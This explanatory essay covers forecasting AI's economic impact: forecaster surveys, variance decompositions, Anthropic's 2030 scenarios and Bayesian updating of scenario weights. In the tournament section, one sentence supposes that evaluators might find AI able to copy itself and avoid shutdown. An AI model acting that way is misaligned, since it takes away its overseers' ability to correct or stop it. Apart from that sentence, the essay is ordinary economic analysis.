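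Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think people may search for evidence that confirms their views, and that this gets easier when a question won't resolve for decades. A forecaster who is wrong about 2100 will probably never find out. Accuracy on short-run questions doesn't help in deciding whose view of long-run risks to trust either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between that accuracy and people's views of those risks.

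In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject, the risk from AI. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

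The two groups agreed almost completely about the arrival of powerful AI but disagreed about what would follow. Sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 percent. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from a different precedent, the extinction of large animals after humans arrived.

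Participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would report that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects were not strong candidates. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the project, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had given AI risk since GPT-4's release, so they had changed their minds about how institutions would respond rather than about the technology.

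### Better AI and ordinary growth

The tournament's growth question was about a remote possibility. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for both ordinary growth forecasts and forecasts under different assumptions about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most participants spent hours on the survey, and the average was eight hours.

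Respondents divided their probability among three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, cuts research projects from years to months or days, and can run robots in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

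On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Each group's median growth forecast for the United States was:

| Annual growth | To 2030 | To 2030, rapid AI | To 2050 | To 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
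| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The figures are averages over the five years up to each date. They are higher than most official and private forecasts, which are typically about 2 percent for the next few years. But no group's median was close to 15 percent, even assuming that machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030. Economists expected the economy in 2050 to be 25 percent larger if they assumed rapid AI progress than if they did not, which is a large gain but not explosive growth.

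Economists justified these numbers mainly with history. The most common reason was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. Some added that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Among the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts, many expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all of this.

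Forecasters who appeal to past lags assume that firms and governments will reorganise at roughly their old speed. That is a strong assumption in a scenario where AI can do the work of the engineers, managers and lawyers who would carry out the reorganisation, but the median forecasts suggest that most economists make it. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey may have encouraged this, because its website prominently displayed past growth figures next to the questions.

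### Is the dispute about AI or about the economy?

In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham compared forecasts of AI's economic effects and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, people mostly agree about what very capable AI would do to growth but disagree about whether it will arrive soon.

Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which splits the total spread of possible outcomes into parts with different causes. Suppose we pick an AI scenario at random, using the economists' probabilities, then pick an economist, and then draw a growth rate from the range that economist thinks possible in that scenario. The result will vary from draw to draw for four reasons:

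| Why forecasts of growth to 2030 vary | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure how fast the economy will grow in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree about growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The last share is about fifty times smaller than the 16.1 percent, but it would be much larger if Cunningham were right about these economists.

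A simple average shows why the pace of AI matters so little here. The economists' median forecasts were 2.0 percent growth in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Weighting these by the probabilities of the scenarios gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent.

An economist with these views who became certain of rapid progress would raise the forecast by only 0.8 points. The middle half of the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario spanned twice that, from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

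Cunningham could still be right about other people. Suppose two people both expect growth of 30 percent with rapid AI and 2 percent without it. If one gives rapid AI a 5 percent chance and the other 50 percent, their average forecasts are 3.4 and 16 percent, and the whole difference is about pace. Published forecasts of AI's addition to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), but few people at the upper end took part in the survey. One who did, the superforecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance and forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 percent in their pooled distributions, which limited how much a forecast like that could affect the results.

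The scenarios could also hide some disagreement about AI. Two economists would choose the same scenario even if one imagined AI barely passing the threshold for rapid progress and the other imagined it going far beyond. The decomposition would then count the difference between their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small because respondents' written explanations described similar kinds of AI.

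In February 2026, members of a separate expert panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than the survey's respondents had, yet their economic forecasts were almost the same. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the most common forecast of AI's importance among superforecasters on the institute's panel also rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". If economic forecasts barely change when expectations of AI do, the dispute is at least partly about how economies respond. Coey similarly attributes the divide between economists and AI optimists largely to how much weight they give weak links.

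### Why the same evidence doesn't bring people together

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists' reasons reflect "priors about economics and institutions" more than the scenario they were given. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. People whose priors are far apart can interpret evidence the same way and still disagree.

Take the tournament's medians of 2.75 and 25 percent for growth above 15 percent. Suppose a new AI result is three times as likely in a world heading for such growth as in one that isn't, and both sides accept this. Each multiplies its odds by three:

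- Someone at 2.75 percent has odds of about 0.028, which become 0.085, or a probability of 8 percent.
- Someone at 25 percent has odds of 0.33, which become 1, or a probability of 50 percent.

Both have become more confident, but the gap between them has grown from 22 points to 42. To reach even odds, the sceptic would need evidence about 35 times as likely if the world is heading for fast growth as if it is not.

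Both sides use history to support their priors, so it doesn't settle which prior is reasonable. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in *Asterisk* magazine, the AI economist Tamay Besiroglu argues that growth has accelerated so much since early farming that a further acceleration would be close to a historical norm. He also cites the double-digit growth of China, South Korea and Singapore. Economists in the survey found no such case among developed economies. The Asian examples show that institutions can cope with growth of 10 percent or more, but these countries were adopting technologies that others had already invented.

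### What forecasters will know by 2030

Many of the tournament's remaining questions resolve in 2030, as do the survey's nearer forecasts. Growth will be one of the least informative of these tests. The economists' median growth forecasts for the five years to 2030 were 2.5 percent overall and 3.3 percent with rapid AI. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier calculation of how long breaks stay hidden, a five-year average has a standard error of 0.67 points. The 0.8-point difference between the forecasts is about 1.2 standard errors, so a few good years could raise growth that much by chance, without rapid AI.

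The share of working hours in which people use generative AI should be more revealing. Economists expected 10.1 percent in 2030, or 24.2 percent if AI advances rapidly. American workers reported 4.1 percent in late 2024 and 6.3 percent in mid-2026. If adoption continues at that pace, the share will reach about 11 percent in 2030, close to the economists' overall forecast. If the true figure is above 20 percent, the past will have been a poor guide to how quickly workers adapt, even if growth is still near 2.5 percent.

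Moll's bet on explosive growth has a deadline of 2033. The tournament's question will be settled early if growth exceeds 15 percent in any single year, which would prove right those who expected it. Otherwise it stays open until 2100.

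## How can a forecaster use the past without assuming that institutions stay the same?

A forecaster can keep the historical record for the parts of a forecast that AI is unlikely to change, and make several forecasts for the parts that it might. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the outcome into parts and find a reference class for each.
2. Mark the parts that depend on institutions.
3. Forecast the whole outcome under several scenarios in which those institutions adapt differently.
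4. Give each scenario a probability, or weight.
5. Write down in advance what evidence would change the weights.

The result still depends on judgement, mostly in the fourth step, but other people can see where the judgement came in and argue with it.

### Splitting the outcome into parts

Splitting a problem into parts doesn't always help. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Direct guesses at the number of American car accidents per year were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and estimates from parts by a factor of about 2. Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six very large quantities but worsened them for three of the four smaller ones, including the number of bank failures in a year.

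These were facts from almanacs, not forecasts, so the lesson for AI is tentative. Next year's growth in an ordinary economy is a small, familiar number, and a forecaster should probably take it from the trend. Breaking an estimate into parts is more useful for an unfamiliar quantity, such as growth in an economy where AI does a third of the work.

The errors in the parts also have to be fairly independent. If two parts are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high. Errors in forecasts about AI tend to go in the same direction, because AI that improves faster than expected will probably be able to do more tasks, save more time on each and attract more users. Forecasters can deal with this by using scenarios, in which they first assume a pace of AI progress and then estimate all the parts for that pace.

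For AI's effect on growth, the parts might look like this:

| Part | Possible reference class | Institutions that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Years until people first use AI | Digital technologies invented since 2000 | Few |
| Time saved on each task | Trials of AI tools at work | Professions that require checks |
| Years until firms reorganise | Factories after electrification, offices after the PC | Firms |
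| Time displaced workers need to find other work | Past changes of occupation | Labour markets |
| Years until governments write workable rules | Laws on railways and electricity | States |

### Marking the parts that depend on institutions

Rida Qadri, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Remi Denton of Google Research propose a way to sort the parts in *AI is (not) the new*. They object that people who call AI the new printing press or the new electricity rarely explain which property the two technologies share. Their "diagnostic analogy" requires three answers:

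- **The site**, meaning the activity that the technology enters. In newsrooms the telegraph shortened the time between an event and its report. In commodity markets the same wires gave rise to modern financial speculation.
- **The governing logic**, or the principle by which the technology works there. A library index points readers to a source, while a language model composes an answer from statistical patterns.
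- **The mechanism** that carries out the logic. Card catalogues and search engines both point to sources, but with very different machinery.

The answers help separate structural consequences, which the mechanism makes unavoidable, from contingent ones, which also depend on other conditions. For example, printing contributed to the break-up of the Catholic Church only because reformers translated texts into everyday languages and local princes protected the reformers.

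Qadri and her colleagues write about culture and knowledge, but their questions also apply to economic growth. The logic of the electric motor in factories was to deliver power to each machine separately, and its mechanism was a small motor on a wire. Freedom from the overhead shafts was a structural consequence. The forty-year wait was largely contingent, because it depended on mill owners, utility laws and the supply of trained workers. A forecaster using this history to predict AI's effects asks whether AI has the property that produced the structural consequence. For the contingent one, she asks whether today's institutions resemble the old ones, and whether AI could do some of their adapting for them.

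The boundary between fixed and institutional parts is debatable, as Qadri and her colleagues acknowledge. For example, outsiders' inability to trace how an AI model reached an answer may be unavoidable, or it may result from companies' choices about what to study and publish. Marking an uncertain part as institutional is safer, because a needless scenario adds only a little work, while treating a changeable part as fixed can make the whole forecast wrong.

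### Anthropic's three scenarios

The scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026 are a detailed example of the third step. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and their three co-authors build AI's effect on productivity from four parts:

rise in TFP ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain per task.

In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent by 2030. (The 0.45 is a logarithmic gain, equivalent to a task becoming 57 percent more productive.) GDP rises more, by 8.3 percent, mainly because higher returns attract investment.

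In the model, AI then takes over some of the work in management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. Some people lose those jobs and look for work elsewhere. Unemployment depends on how many have to change occupation, how hard that is, and how quickly pay adjusts and other employers hire.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
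| Tasks AI can affect | | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per task | | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

When the gain is measured in logarithms, as in the formula, none of the first three inputs is more than three times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, yet their product is 20 times as high. A forecaster therefore has to multiply the inputs within each scenario before averaging across scenarios. If all three scenarios are considered equally likely, this method gives 0.102, almost 50% higher than the 0.069 that results from averaging each input first and then multiplying.

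Much of the model still comes from the past, even in the extreme scenario. In every scenario, Korinek and his co-authors use the same historical estimates of how fast new ideas get harder to find, and they don't vary how quickly pay adjusts or how readily investors supply capital. GDP in the extreme scenario is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but it would be 21 percent higher if investors responded much less readily and 43 percent higher if capital were unlimited at today's returns. No past record shows how investors behave when an economy grows by 15 percent a year.

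Other institutional inputs do change between scenarios. In the modest scenario, one new task for people appears for every two that AI automates, roughly the American pace from 1987 to 2017. In the extreme scenario, none appear. The difficulty of changing occupation is based initially on job moves in 2010–19. For the substantial scenario, Korinek and his co-authors used a narrower reference class. Unemployed managers and professionals moved into manual or service work only 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office workers, so the substantial scenario makes such moves about half as easy. The extreme scenario halves the ease again, which is an assumption because AI has not yet displaced enough workers to measure the effect.

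The scenarios therefore change some of the ways firms and labour markets adapt, but not how governments adapt. They contain no new regulation or aid for the unemployed. They also leave out recessions, any fall in spending when people lose their jobs, and robots that could take over physical work. Faster research adds very little to growth by 2030 in the scenarios, and Korinek and his co-authors say this estimate is probably too low.

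Anthropic sells AI models, so it benefits if customers and investors expect AI to have large effects, and the estimate of how many tasks AI already affects comes from how people use its product Claude. The company also campaigns on AI's economic consequences. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the scenarios, says they will inform the company's policy proposals, and in June 2026 Anthropic had already published a policy framework about sharing the gains from AI. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told policymakers to "get ready to spend", according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

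There are also reasons not to dismiss the work as advocacy. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter McCrory, a co-author, is publicly much less alarmed about jobs than Anthropic's chief executive. The paper lists its inputs in a table, and anyone can change the main ones in an online version. Outside economists, including Acemoglu and Moll, commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible.

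The second complaint has some support. In the modest scenario, people do 4 percent of the economy's tasks with AI in 2030, but American workers reported in mid-2026 that AI already assisted in 6.3 percent of their work hours. Hours and tasks are different measures, and workers may overestimate their use of AI, but the gap suggests that the modest scenario starts too low.

### Weighting the scenarios

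Korinek and his co-authors attach no probabilities to their scenarios. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, but a forecaster cannot simply apply that figure to the scenarios, because it is the chance of a capability, not of how institutions would respond to it.

The following illustration uses simple scenarios for American GDP growth over the next ten years. The numbers are invented, though past data give them some support:

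- **Old pattern:** growth stays at 2.2 percent a year, with a weight of 80 percent.
- **Faster adaptation:** firms and governments reorganise much sooner than they did for electricity, and growth rises to 4 percent. This gets 17 percent. The base rate of past breaks in American productivity growth gives a one-in-three chance of a break within ten years, and 17 percent is half of that, for breaks upward.
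- **Full break:** growth reaches 15 percent, with a weight of 3 percent. The reference classes for explosive growth gave chances from 0.3 to 10 percent over ten years.

The mean is

0.80 × 2.2 + 0.17 × 4 + 0.03 × 15 = 2.9 percent.

The mean growth forecast of 2.9 percent matches none of the three scenarios. It is too high for the most likely scenario and far too low for the most disruptive one. A government that budgeted for 2.9 percent would probably run short of money, and it would still be unprepared for mass unemployment if the full break came. The mean also depends heavily on the least certain number. The full break has a weight of only 3 percent but accounts for more than half of the difference between 2.2 and 2.9. The forecaster should therefore publish the three scenarios and their weights along with the mean.

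Now suppose that a year passes and growth turns out to be 4 percent. As before, assume that yearly growth scatters around its average, here each scenario's, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by how well its scenario predicted the result:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−(actual growth − predicted growth)² / (2 × 1.5²)).

The weights are then rescaled to add up to 100 percent.

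| Scenario | Starting weight | Fit with 4% growth | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pattern (2.2%) | 80% | 0.49 | 70% |
| Faster adaptation (4%) | 17% | 1 | 30% |
| Full break (15%) | 3% | about 0.000000000002 | about 0% |

One year of 4 percent growth nearly doubles the forecaster's probability of faster adaptation from 17 percent. The old pattern is still more than twice as likely, because 4 percent growth is not unusual for an economy that averages 2.2 percent. A year of 2.2 percent growth would have lowered the probability of faster adaptation to 9 percent.

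### When the break may still lie ahead

The arithmetic in the last row of the table is correct, but it shows only that growth of 15 percent had not begun by that year. People who expect a full break mostly expect it later, once AI can replace workers throughout the economy, so they would also have predicted an ordinary year. That year's growth is therefore only weak evidence against a later break.

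To allow for a later start, the forecaster can divide the 3 percent among possible starting dates. Suppose the break is equally likely to begin in each of the next ten years and growth is 2.2 percent until then. A first-year break then gets only 0.3 points, and the ordinary result rules out only those. The other 2.7 points are on later breaks, which look the same as the old pattern until they begin.

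Growth before the break might not be 2.2 percent, though. In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth starts at 4.2 percent and takes until 2040 to reach nearly 10. If the road to a full break leads through several years of 4 percent growth, then a year of 4 percent is evidence for the break:

| Scenario | Starting weight | Break begins at once or never | Break may come later, after 2.2% growth | Break may come later, after 4% growth |
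|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pattern | 80% | 70% | 68% | 66% |
| Faster adaptation | 17% | 30% | 30% | 29% |
| Full break | 3% | about 0% | 2.3% | 4.6% |

So the same year of data can rule out the full break, lower its chance slightly or raise its chance by half, depending on how the forecaster believes such a break would develop. She should decide this before the data arrive.

The forecast for each year also depends on when the break might start. If the possible starting dates are spread over ten years, the mean is only 2.5 percent for the first year and rises to 2.9 percent by the tenth. The forecaster should give some probability to later dates, or ten years without a break would wrongly reduce the chance of one to zero. Faster adaptation may start late too, so the forecaster should spread its possible starting dates in the same way. The Bayesian method for forecasting through structural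 breaks similarly includes the chance of breaks that have not yet happened.

### What would change the weights

Growth is a slow and noisy signal, so the forecaster needs others. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure how useful a question is by its value of information:

value = uncertainty now − average uncertainty once the answer is known.

Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is 1 when the chance is 50 percent and 0 when the outcome is certain. The average depends on both how likely each answer is and how far it would move the forecast.

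Suppose the forecaster gives the old pattern a 20 percent chance (17 plus 3) of ending. One possible signal is that AI assists in more than 20 percent of working hours in 2030. Say the chance of this is 60 percent if the old pattern is ending and 10 percent if it is not, which makes it 20 percent likely overall. Seeing the signal would raise the forecast from 20 to 60 percent, and not seeing it would lower the forecast to 10. The expected reduction in entropy is 0.72 − (0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.47) = 0.15 bits.

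Growth above 10 percent in a single year would settle the matter, but if it has only a 1 percent chance of happening by 2030, watching for it has a value of about 0.02. The forecaster would learn more on average by watching working hours.

A useful indicator also has to be specific enough to have a clear answer. Dai and colleagues give "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" as an example of a question that is too vague. They asked eight AI models to propose informative questions about 293 events on a prediction market, and checked how far the market's odds moved when the answers became known. Even the best models did only slightly better than a baseline that used random dates. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that an indicator can seem relevant and still be of little use to a forecaster.

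These indicators should help to separate the old pattern from faster adaptation:

| Indicator | Recent reading | Evidence of faster adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours in which AI assists | 6.3% in mid-2026 | Above 20% in 2030 |
| Output of programmers who adopt all the AI tools | 180% more saved changes, 30% more releases | Releases rise almost as much as saved changes |
| Time from application to decision in public offices | No consistent series | A large fall without a fall in applications |
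| Unemployment among managers, professionals, sales and office staff | About 2.9% | Little rise even as AI takes over much of their work |

Low unemployment could mean that workers are moving quickly to new jobs or that AI has displaced few of them, so the forecaster has to read the last row together with the first.

A forecaster needs different indicators for a full break, because growth may not change noticeably beforehand. The forecaster can watch for the conditions that would make a break possible, such as cheap robots that do general physical work, research projects that run from idea to tested result without people, and laws that let AI make decisions that now require a person's signature. Labour's share of income is less helpful. It falls from 60 to 45 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario, but it was already falling, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the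 economy* (2026) puts it at a record low of 53 percent on another measure.

Anthropic's economists told Axios that the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, although other shocks might hide the early signs. Their projections suggest that data on AI use will distinguish the paths better than data on output. At the start of 2028, people would do about 2 percent of tasks with AI in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. AI's total addition to TFP would differ by only about half a percentage point between the modest and substantial scenarios, too little to notice in national figures.

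### Do the weights only restate the forecaster's prior?

Critics can object that this procedure makes a forecaster's opinion look more precise than it is. Someone who doubts that AI will change much chooses 80, 17 and 3, someone else chooses 30, 40 and 30, and each result just reflects the numbers chosen.

The objection weakens with time when the choice is between the old pattern and faster adaptation. Suppose two forecasters ignore the full break, and one gives faster adaptation a 5 percent chance while the other gives it 50 percent. After one year of 4 percent growth, their estimates rise to 10 and 67 percent. After ten years of growth averaging 4 percent, both are at about 99 percent or higher. Indicators such as working hours could bring the estimates together sooner if the forecasters agree beforehand on what each reading would mean.

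The objection is largely correct for the full break. Forecasters cannot use growth figures to correct a wrong weight until the break begins, and reference classes only narrow the weight to between 0.3 and 10 percent. Across that range, if any change in the weight is offset by the weight on the old pattern, the mean forecast runs from 2.5 to 3.8 percent. A forecaster should report that range.

Whether the range matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now to prepare an emergency income scheme that would save $50 billion in a full break. The scheme is worth its cost if the chance of a break is above 2 percent, so the government can't avoid the argument about priors. If the scheme would save $500 billion, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent, and forecasters at both ends of the range would recommend it despite disagreeing about the chance of a break.
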